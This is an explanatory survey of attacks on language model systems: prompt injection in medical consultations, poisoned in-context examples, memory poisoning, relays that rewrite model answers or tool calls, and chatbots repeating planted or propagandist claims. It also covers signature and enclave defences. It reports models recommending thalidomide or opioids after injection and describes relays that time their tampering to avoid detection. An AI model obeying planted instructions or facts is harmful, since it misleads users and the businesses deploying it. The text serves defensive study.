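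Planted facts still seem harder to resist than planted instructions. In the table above, an attacker who made 15 injection attempts had a 20.8% chance of success against GPT-5.5. In experiments by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a single document that framed a falsehood as an update succeeded on 79% of questions with the same model. This difference would be consistent with training that can teach a model to ignore instructions in documents but not new information, though the tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much.

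### Planted instructions in medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether injected text could make a model recommend dangerous treatments. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient consults a model over six turns. The patient describes a complaint, answers questions and asks for treatment in turn 3. The model gives its main recommendation in turn 4. The patient then asks about safety, and the model gives follow-up advice in turn 6.

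The main experiment used three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each of the 12 scenarios three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. A program added the injected text to the patient's message in turn 3. In seven scenarios, the text used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product seem appropriate. In the other five, which had the highest potential for harm, it included invented research findings or clinical guidelines. These resemble AuthChain's invented authorities, except that they came with instructions.

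Five clinicians agreed on a harm level for each scenario. The table gives the number of injected conversations in which the model made the unsafe recommendation in turn 4.

| Harm level | Scenarios | Example | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | Red ginseng for diabetes | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | Oxycodone, an opioid, for a severe cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | 5 | Thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

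The article appears to have swapped the last two totals, giving 45 conversations for high harm and 36 for extremely high harm. With nine runs per scenario, the four high-harm scenarios make 36 conversations and the five extremely high-harm scenarios make 45. The individual failures the article describes also fit the order in the table. The error hardly affects the rates, which are 91.7% and 93.3%.

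The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%. Without it, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108. The injection worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. All six failed injections were on Claude 3 Haiku, including all three of its thalidomide conversations.

By turn 6, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations. Claude repeated it much less often (38.9%) than Gemini (86.1%) or GPT-4o-mini (83.3%). The results at this turn are less clear for the opioid scenarios, because the models gave inappropriate advice in half of the injected conversations but also in 10 of the 36 without an injection.

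A smaller experiment in October 2025 tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. Code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five out of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. None recommended it in the control runs. The rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. For five out of five, the 95% confidence interval includes true rates as low as 48%.

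These success rates are much higher than those in the 2026 system cards, mainly because Lee and colleagues put the text in the patient's own message, which the model is supposed to follow. If the same text were in a retrieved page, the model would have reason to distrust its instructions. The study therefore measures what happens when an attacker controls the user's side of the conversation, for instance through a malicious browser extension, so its 94% success rate can't be assumed to apply to a poisoned medical leaflet. The study also shows that a model's knowledge of a severe, well-known danger may not stop it from giving harmful advice when a trusted part of the context tells it to.

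### Learning from four examples

An in-context example changes the answer less directly than a stated fact about the question or an order does, because the model infers a pattern from the example.

Suppose the bank's assistant first sorts messages into "urgent", which go to the fraud team, and "routine", which go to a queue. The operator puts four labeled messages into the context and adds a new one, "I left my card on the train." The model continues the pattern by labeling the new message. This is in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the examples stop having an effect once they are removed from the context.

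| Example message | Correct labels | One label changed | Two labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| My card was stolen this morning | Urgent | **Routine** | **Routine** |
| What time do you close? | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Someone is using my account | Urgent | Urgent | **Routine** |
| How do I change my address? | Routine | Routine | Routine |

With the correct labels, the examples and the ordinary meaning of "urgent" support the same answer. If one label is changed, the example most like the new message is labeled "routine", but the message about account misuse still suggests that security problems are urgent, so the model might give either answer. If two labels are changed, no example is labeled "urgent", and the most obvious pattern is that everything is routine. A model that relies on the normal meaning of the words may still answer "urgent".

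*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the order of the examples, the choice of labels and the layout all affect how a model resolves the conflict, and that larger models can set aside what a label ordinarily means. Here too, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, since it may be better at learning the wrong rule.

The customer wouldn't see a false statement in this case. The message about the lost card would simply wait in the wrong queue.

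### From eight bad answers to unrelated questions

Changed labels affect the task that the examples demonstrate. Liu and colleagues tested whether bad examples can also affect answers on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either risky investments or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them about other subjects. In one condition, the harmful answers appeared as demonstrations, each after the question it answered, and the context ended with a space for the model's own answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult.

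Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which is roughly how well the response fits with human values and safety. A response counted as harmful if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

Demonstrations produced harmful responses more often than documents did, by 30.0 percentage points for investments and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. On the 35 questions not closely related to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, investment demonstrations still led to harmful responses 28.6% of the time, against 1.1% for documents. In one case, a person who felt isolated after moving abroad was advised to cut off their social support and force themselves to adapt.

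Liu and colleagues tested the effects of content and framing separately by giving the model harmful or safe documents, with or without an instruction to continue the documents' style and decisions. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on the 35 unrelated questions.

| Documents in the context | Instruction to continue | Investments | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
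| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

To have much effect, the input had to include both harmful behaviour and some reason for the model to treat it as a pattern to follow. Harmful text alone and the instruction alone each did almost nothing. The question-and-answer layout did not explain the effect, because the same pairs had none when the researchers labelled them as bad examples or as other people's cases.

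This result is consistent with the success of planted facts, because a document can make a model give out a changed phone number without making it reckless about anything else.

The effect also depends on the model. The gap between demonstrations and documents was smaller for Grok 4.1 (10.9 points for investments) and absent for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Human raters who didn't know the conditions confirmed the main contrasts. They also found that the automatic judge had missed some harmful responses, so the rates for the susceptible models are probably a little too low.

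Liu and colleagues then ran a retrieval test, the closest of their experiments to a RAG system. They built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers on investment questions and 2.6% on sports questions were unsafe. When it presented the same documents as something to continue, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect was much weaker outside the documents' own subject. On the full set of questions, the investment documents raised the rate only from 0% to 4.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

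An attacker who plants bad examples in a document would therefore often need to plant an instruction as well. Liu and colleagues tried two such instructions in the user's message, one of which claimed false authority. Harmful responses to unrelated questions rose to between 40.0% and 56.2%. Adding a one-paragraph system message that described the whole block as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero out of 105 responses in all four tests. The attacks weren't designed to defeat that message, so zero is probably optimistic.

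### Examples the operator never wrote

An operator who writes four examples by hand knows what they contain, but some systems automatically choose examples from a store of earlier questions and answers, based on their similarity to the new question. If the bank fills this store with past conversations that customers rated highly, an attacker can hold a conversation, steer it to a bad answer and give it five stars. The assistant may then use that answer as a model when answering other customers.

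Code assistants are exposed in a similar way, because a code sample is both a source of information and something to copy. Xu and colleagues list attacks that steer generated code through poisoned examples, documentation or dependencies (the outside packages that a program loads). Greshake and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, by hiding an instruction in a comment inside a package. The instruction took effect when the programmer opened the package in the editor, but the attack was fragile and worked much less well inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues also suggested a subtler version, in which the documentation contains additional examples of bad code. This documentation would contain no instructions, so a search for hidden ones would find nothing.

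An agent's memory is another source of examples, because the agent may save a record of how it handled a task and retrieve it for a similar task. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks, AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft, that plant records in such a memory to influence what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. A planted record can look like the agent's own experience.

The record's influence may depend on where the software puts it in the context. Liu and colleagues placed the same harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool, such as a search function. Without an instruction to continue, neither placement had much effect, and the rate of harmful responses stayed between 0% and 4.8%. With the instruction, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 points in both cases, but Grok's depended on the placement. Grok's rate for investments reached 35.2% when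 the answers appeared as its own earlier turns, but stayed below 2% when they came from a tool. Software that merges everything into one block of notes removes the source information that protected Grok.

### Why memory makes the effect last

A poisoned document affects an answer only while the retriever can find it. Memory removes this limit. Write M for the contents of the memory before session n, S for the full text of that session, and W for the rule by which the software decides what to save. Then:

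memory after session n: M′ = M ∪ W(S)

answer in the next session: a = G(q, R(q, K), R(q, M′))

The attacker's page only has to be in the corpus K during session n. If its text gets into S and the software saves it, the record is in M′. Even if the bank then finds the page and deletes it from K, R(q, M′) will still return the record. If the assistant repeats the false number in its next answer and the software saves that conversation too, the memory will hold a second copy in the assistant's own words, with no link to the original page.

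In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed how a planted instruction can return through retrieval, using a chat application they built on GPT-4. The instruction made the model save part of the attack in its long-term memory. After they reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then retrieved the instruction, followed it again, and started to talk like a pirate, a harmless sign that the attack had worked.

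That demonstration needed a user to ask for the memory, whereas the loop *MemoryDojo* describes runs automatically. The storage rates Pulipaka and colleagues measured suggest that getting the false record saved isn't a serious obstacle either.

The delay makes the cause hard to find. A customer might ask the bank's assistant to summarise a web page in March, receive a correct summary, and lose their card in September. By then the page may no longer exist. If each customer has a separate memory, the damage stays with that customer. But Greshake and colleagues point out that an injection written into a shared memory can spread from one application to others. If all the bank's customers share a memory, one conversation could change the number for everyone.

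## Can an answer be altered after the model has written it?

The attacks described so far change what the model reads, but a relay can change the answer after the model has written it. Suppose the bank's corpus is clean, the retriever returns genuine passages, and the model writes "Call 555-0100 to report a lost card." A relay between the bank and the model can change two digits and pass on "Call 555-0199 to report a lost card." The provider's log then contains the right number and the bank's log contains the wrong one, but normally nobody compares the two.

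The relay receives the model's answer, a, and sends the bank a′ = T(a). An honest relay leaves the answer unchanged, so a′ = a. In either case, the bank sees only a′.

### Why encryption doesn't prevent it

Applications usually encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and the relay is an endpoint of both the connection to the bank and the connection to the provider. TLS therefore stops others on the network from reading or altering the traffic, but not the relay. Stricter certificate checks would only confirm that the bank had reached the relay it chose.

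The operator gives the attacker access by entering the relay's address in the application's settings, so the attacker doesn't have to break anything. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) lists ordinary reasons for using a relay: it can offer one key for many providers, lower costs, and a fallback when a provider fails. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 popular agents and chat interfaces it examined accept the user's own credentials or a custom address.

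Relays can also form chains. In an example Crosley takes from the research literature, a developer buys access to a model from a reseller, which buys it from an aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial relay OpenRouter, which calls the company hosting the model. Each of these companies can read and edit the answer, but the developer has configured only the reseller and can't see the others.

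### What 428 relays did

The main field evidence comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), for which Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 relays from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley's description of the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each relay and used it to connect a coding agent running in a sandbox (an isolated environment). They gave the agent tasks that involved running commands, installing software and handling files. The agent executed every tool call (a structured instruction from the model, such as a command to run) that came back, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic to see whether anyone used them later.

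| What the relay did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 relays, or 2.1%, injected code. This could be an undercount, because two of the nine hid the injection by waiting for certain conditions. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, so a bank that tested it with 20 questions would have seen nothing wrong. The other injected code only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in one of two programming languages.

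The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded enterprise services, so the 2.1% doesn't apply to a bank that has a contract with a large cloud company. The figure also covers only tool calls. A relay that changed a phone number in a sentence wouldn't have met the researchers' definition, and the study doesn't estimate how often that happens.

An honest operator can pass on altered answers too. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy relays, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 401 of these ran commands without asking for approval. Attackers can also compromise the relay software. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how attackers got code into LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, in March 2026. The code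 had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

### One changed field

Liu and colleagues measured how often relays misbehave. To see what a relay can achieve by rewriting a single field of a tool call, Luo and colleagues ran their own tampering relay on new-api, a popular open-source program, with five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | What the figure counts | With tampering | For comparison |
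|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Django | Bug fixes that fail a hidden security test | 69.0% | 10.5% with an honest relay |
| APPS | Solutions with a planted weakness, among those that pass the public tests | 99.7% | 0% with an honest relay |
| ASB | Tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's action | 89.1% | 42.6% with direct prompt injection |

SWE-bench Django uses real bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. The model wrote a correct fix, and the relay then added a security flaw. The public tests check only whether the bug is gone, so a developer could see a passing result and accept the flaw. Only 51.7% of the tampered fixes passed, so at most that share both fixed the bug and hid a flaw. The sample was small, with 12 bug reports and five models, and the 95% interval around the 69.0% runs from 57.6% to 77.4%.

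The test used 100 problems per model from APPS, a larger set of programming exercises. The 99.7% success rate covers only solutions that passed the public tests. Across all tasks, the attack succeeded on 72.6%.

Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests agents in ten roles. The 42.6% figure is for malicious text in the user's request. Injection through material the agent reads, which is closer to a poisoned document, succeeded on 28.1% of tasks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with prompt injection is not like for like. An injection works only if the model follows it, whereas the relay edits the answer after the model has finished, so training the model to resist injection has no effect on the relay's edit.

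These percentages don't predict how often a relay could mislead a customer with an altered sentence, because they depend on whether software accepts and executes a changed command and whether a test detects the change. A customer who reads an altered phone number might dial it, or might first compare it with the one printed on a bank statement.

The relay has the same access to a text answer as to a tool call, and a sentence may be easier to alter because it doesn't have to run, pass any tests or get past a permission prompt. Looking for suspicious content is unlikely to help. Luo and colleagues tried several content detectors on the altered code, and at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django. The altered code was valid and looked plausible. An altered answer can look plausible too, since 555-0199 looks just as much like a bank's phone number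 as 555-0100 does.

### How a signature exposes the change

A signature lets the bank detect changes to a message without judging its content. The provider computes a hash of the message, a short value that changes if even one character changes, and signs the hash with its secret key. The bank recomputes the hash from the message it received and uses the provider's published public key to check the signature against it. A relay without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered message.

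The difficulty is that honest relays alter messages as well. Suppose the model answers by calling a tool that displays a contact, and the relay's software reorders the fields:

sent: {"label": "Lost cards", "number": "555-0100"}

received: {"number": "555-0100", "label": "Lost cards"}

Reordering the characters in an answer changes its hash even when the meaning stays the same, so a bank that checks a signature over the whole message would reject a correct answer. Changes in spacing cause the same problem, and so can the way a relay reassembles an answer that arrives in pieces.

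Luo and colleagues' scheme, sign-c, avoids this with a canonical form, a standard way to write the same content. A function κ reduces the response to its tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. Both orderings above have the same canonical form, but a changed digit gives a different one. The provider signs:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here H is the hash function, q the request, c the tool-call part of the response, s the session and t the turn within it. The exchange then goes as follows:

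1. A small program next to the bank's application, the local verifier, signs the outgoing request.
2. A gateway at the provider checks that signature and gives the request to the model.
3. The model responds. The gateway computes b, signs it and sends the response back through the relay.
4. The verifier computes b again from its own copy of the request and from the response it received. It releases the response to the application only if the two values match and the signature is valid.

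Including the session and turn stops the relay from replaying an old, genuine response, and signing the request stops it from altering the question to get a false answer with a valid signature.

The relay could also delete the signature, which would work if the verifier accepted unsigned responses. To prevent this, the verifier follows a policy that this provider always signs, and rejects any response without a signature. It must get this policy and the public key by a route that the relay doesn't control. It can fetch them directly from the provider's website, or the developers can include them in the verifier. The relay can still refuse to forward the response, but the bank would notice.

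In the tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and none of 694 untampered ones. With a sample that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took. The test of harmless reformatting covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program, not answers that arrive in pieces or relays that convert between providers' formats.

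Sign-c doesn't sign free prose, which is an important limit for a help assistant. If the model writes "Call 555-0100" as a sentence, the relay can change the number without invalidating the signature on the tool calls. When Luo and colleagues extended the signature to prose, verification rejected every reformatted response. The bank could work around this by having the model return the number through a tool call, as in the example above, and letting its own software write the sentence. An optional part of sign-c also encrypts the message body between the provider and the verifier. Such encryption normally reveals edits, but Luo and colleagues still list prose among what the scheme doesn't authenticate.

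### Relays inside secure hardware

Another approach is to make the relay unable to edit the text. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or modify. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program running in the enclave.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a relay called AEGIS that handles text inside an enclave and keeps accounts and billing outside it. A small program on the client's side checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which passes the text to the provider and returns the answer unmodified. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, but not their contents.

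| | Provider signature (sign-c) | Attested relay (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | The provider and the application | The relay's operator and the application |
| Protects a written sentence | Not by the signature | Yes |
| Added time per request | About 3 ms | About 6 ms |
| What the bank has to trust | The provider's key and the local verifier | The hardware, the enclave's code and the client-side check |

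AEGIS has two advantages for the bank's assistant. It protects the whole answer, including prose, and it works without the provider's cooperation. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe.

An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Somebody still has to read the code, build it and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles the text to 851 lines for this reason. They also planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them; one found eight and the other all ten. Similarly, according to Phala's *Verify signature*, the documentation for a commercial attested gateway, a successful check shows that the gateway is running a reviewed version only if the customer has independently obtained a list of approved versions.

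Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound and that the provider and the model are honest. They leave out attacks that extract secrets from the hardware through physical measurements or timing.

### Do the major providers sign their answers?

Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider whose interface offers signatures on tool calls, according to a post by Crosley revised in October 2026. They tested four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and none checked whether a response had changed on the way. They propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool call, the reason the model stopped and a random value chosen by the client.

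The cryptography is standard, and *Sign your outputs* (meawoppl, March 2026) argued that every major laboratory could start signing outputs immediately. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that relays can't alter them.

Some smaller companies already provide signatures for model responses. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a service that signs every response, with a signature that covers the model's name, the prompt and the full output, including prose. The signature would fail verification if a relay reformatted the text.

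Until the major providers sign their answers, an application that uses an ordinary relay can only inspect the answers it receives. Liu and colleagues tested one defence that blocked any command that downloaded from an unapproved website or installed an unapproved package. Crosley reports that it stopped every injection in a synthetic test, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, but failed every time against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could, for example, host the harmful file on an approved site.

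### What the signature does for the lost card

Suppose the bank's provider signs its answers, and the bank's assistant returns phone numbers through a tool call. If the relay changes 555-0100 to 555-0199, the verifier computes a hash that doesn't match the signed one and rejects the answer. The customer gets an error message instead of the attacker's number, and the bank learns that something on the route altered the text.

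Suppose the relay forwards every answer unchanged, but the corpus contains the planted notice about a new number. The model reads the notice and writes 555-0199. The provider signs this answer, the relay forwards it, and the verifier accepts it. The signature is valid because the model did write the answer. An attested relay would also deliver the false number.

If the bank verifies the answer on its own server, a malicious plug-in in the customer's browser can still change the number afterwards. Moving the check into the browser wouldn't solve this, since the plug-in could alter the page after the check finished.

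### Signing the documents

The bank also needs signatures on its documents to catch the planted notice. The team that approves help pages could sign each one, and the indexing software could refuse any page without a valid signature, which would keep an outsider's notice out of the corpus. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) places the check later, just before the text enters the model's context. This would also catch a genuine page that somebody had altered in a cache, like the passages in Fasolino's experiment.

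Since the retriever returns passages and not whole pages, each passage needs its own hash or signature. Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk, outlines such a design. The system assigns a cryptographic code to each passage when it enters the collection, and the answer carries the information needed to trace it back. If a passage has changed in the meantime, the system can decline to answer. For the bank, the record attached to an answer could take this form:

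receipt = Sign(bank's key, ⟨H(q), H(p₁), …, H(p₅), H(a)⟩)

An auditor could later use the receipt to confirm that the system had retrieved these five passages for this question and delivered this answer. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) specifies a system that issues such receipts in regulated industries. But the receipt doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the listed passages. Checking that requires measuring how much each passage influenced the answer.

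A bank that pays another company to run its retriever also can't tell whether that company searched the agreed collection properly. VERIF, a method from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lets the company prove that the passages it returned are the ones the agreed search procedure selects from the agreed version of the index. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it doesn't reveal the rest of the collection. But if the planted notice was already in that version, the company can correctly prove that the notice belongs at the top of the results.

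The speaker in the PCA talk acknowledges the same limit. The method detects changes made after a passage has received its code, but not a passage that was false from the start. The speaker hopes it will stop 58% to 60% of attacks but gives no test results. Research on protecting the corpus is also scarce. Xu and colleagues counted 42 works mainly about attacking the corpus and only 4 mainly about defending it through integrity checks, records of origin or repair.

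According to *Beyond the Document* (2026), a signature authenticates a statement but not the facts behind it. The bank's signature is valid even on a page where an employee has mistyped the number. An insider with permission to publish, or an outsider who takes over that insider's account, can get the false notice signed in the normal way. The signature on the 2023 leaflet also stays valid until somebody at the bank revokes it.

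## Have real users been given manipulated answers?

Some users of public chatbots that search the web have very probably received manipulated answers, because live services have repeated planted claims and companies keep trying to plant more. Nobody has published a count of the people affected. The bank can sign its own help pages, but a customer may put the lost-card question to one of these chatbots instead, which searches pages that anyone can publish and few publishers sign.

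### Tests with planted claims

The simplest test is to publish something false and ask chatbots about it. In February 2026, a BBC journalist put an invented claim about himself on his own website, and ChatGPT and Google's AI search repeated it. The same month, SME Today's *New GEO experiment finds competitor sabotage is possible using AI models* (2026) described a test by Reboot Online, an agency that sells generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to get content into chatbots' answers. The agency published damaging, unsupported claims about a person on third-party websites, and some models repeated them. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, reports a similar demonstration by Lasso Security.

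Reboot and Lasso both have something to sell, so they gain from an alarming result. An invented claim is also easier to get into an answer, because no other page discusses it. The bank's real number appears on many pages, and a planted one would have to compete with them.

Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied these agents on questions about which plenty of genuine material exists. They found that the agents keep returning to the same few pages on a topic, however the user words the question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. An attacker who comments on such a page therefore doesn't need to know what users will ask.

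The experiment tested three open-source agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions across 11 topics. It didn't alter any live service. A program intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. The agents usually saw only a search snippet of about 25 words for each page, partly because Reddit blocks them from fetching whole threads. In one case, the program added a recommendation for a nonexistent restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a Reddit snippet about food in Austin, and the agent's report then called it "highly recommended".

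| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that returned the snippet | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The third row is the closest measure of a user's risk. The 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract matches the last row, so it leaves out every run in which the search never found the page.

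Planted text also influenced reports when it was a small part of a longer page. In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. Those words made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet the agents named the invented product in 18% to 31% of all reports. Results varied widely by topic. On weight-loss supplements, no search returned the chosen page, and agents that did read about an invented cryptocurrency named it in at most 30% of reports.

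Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether Reddit's moderators would have removed the comments, or how long a search engine would have kept them in its index. They also couldn't test commercial agents without publishing false content on the live web, which they considered unethical. In their count of two commercial agents' citations, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% from sites where users post the content, but OpenAI's agent took only 3 of 748. A simulation on three research systems therefore doesn't fully support the headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

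### The sanctioned foundation in the Demos study

An audit asks chatbots a set of questions and examines the answers, without planting any content. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report from the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine audited how models handle the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner paramilitary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

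The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote questions based on these claims in English, French and German and put them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts 3,000 answers, four for each combination of claim, language and model.

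Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports the results:

- 16.6% of answers, or about 500, treated the foundation as a legitimate voice, repeated its claims uncritically or endorsed them.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions.
- 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

All five models cited the foundation favourably. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat. But an answer that omitted the sanctions may still have handled the claim sensibly, so the first two figures added together don't show that nearly half the answers spread propaganda.

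It is also unclear how many ordinary users could have seen such answers. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that the study used its raw model, not its finished assistant, which has its own reasoning and context checks. Both companies have an interest in the matter, but the difference is real, since a finished product may search differently and have different instructions.

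A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, makes two stronger objections. The first is that the study can't separate retrieval from memory. A model may have learned the foundation's stories in training and repeated them when prompted by a leading question. The links in the answers suggest that retrieval played some part, but a model can also repeat text from its training and cite a page that happens to agree. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped settle this.

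The other objection concerns intent. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and the Demos report treats this as a sign that the pages were built for machines. According to flyingpenguin, the setting is the default in a common WordPress plug-in and also appears on Demos's own page announcing the report. If so, the 98% figure is weak evidence of what the foundation intended. A more telling finding is that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, because a network of sites had made one source look like many.

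### Why the audits disagree

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Four researchers from Manchester and Bern got 5% in their own test. They found links to the network in 8% of answers, usually with a warning, as flyingpenguin recounts. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its questions and for counting cautious answers as failures. NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that its questions were written so that the chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood.

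The researchers from Manchester and Bern blamed data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Links to the network appeared almost only when a question matched a story that only the network had published. If only the network has written about a supposed event, every passage the chatbot retrieves will come from it, as when PoisonedRAG's planted passages filled the whole context.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The wording of a question also matters. The Insider reports that in an audit of four chatbots by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, the share of answers citing Russian sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for openly manipulative ones.

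| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and Bern | Claims linked to the Pravda network | Repeats the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeats the claim, or is too cautious about rejecting it | 33% |
| Miller and colleagues | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | Treats the source as legitimate, or repeats or endorses the claim | 16.6% |
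| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The war in Ukraine, in neutral to manipulative wording | Cites a Russian source | 11% to 24% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Subjects with a data void | Repeats a contested or false claim from a Kremlin-aligned site | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

Differences in question choice and scoring probably explain most of the spread. The 70% rate is for subjects that the researchers already knew lacked good coverage, and it includes answers that gave the claim some context. The Global Disinformation Index says only that the models "on occasion" repeated Kremlin narratives in their own voice without context. None of the audits took its questions from real users, so the percentages don't estimate how often a real user gets propaganda.

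Also, a propaganda site written for human readers would fill a data void just as well as one aimed at chatbots. Leaked documents about "Project 2026", a plan by the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency, are better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that the plan is to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war and NATO. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) reports that the agency created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia. These sources are evidence that the agency wants to influence chatbots, but not that it has succeeded. The agency sells influence, so it has reason to exaggerate its own, and flyingpenguin argues that reports of its success are free advertising.

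### Companies that try to influence assistants

The clearest evidence of deliberate tampering involves ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning, which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons on many websites. The button is a link that passes a ready-made prompt to the reader's assistant. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves the instruction, it becomes a planted memory like those described earlier.

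Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. AI Productivity's *Microsoft Finds 31 Companies Secretly Poisoning AI Chatbot Memories* gives the period as 60 days. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants followed the instructions. There is little doubt about intent, though, because there is no innocent reason to hide an instruction to recommend a company in a request for a summary.

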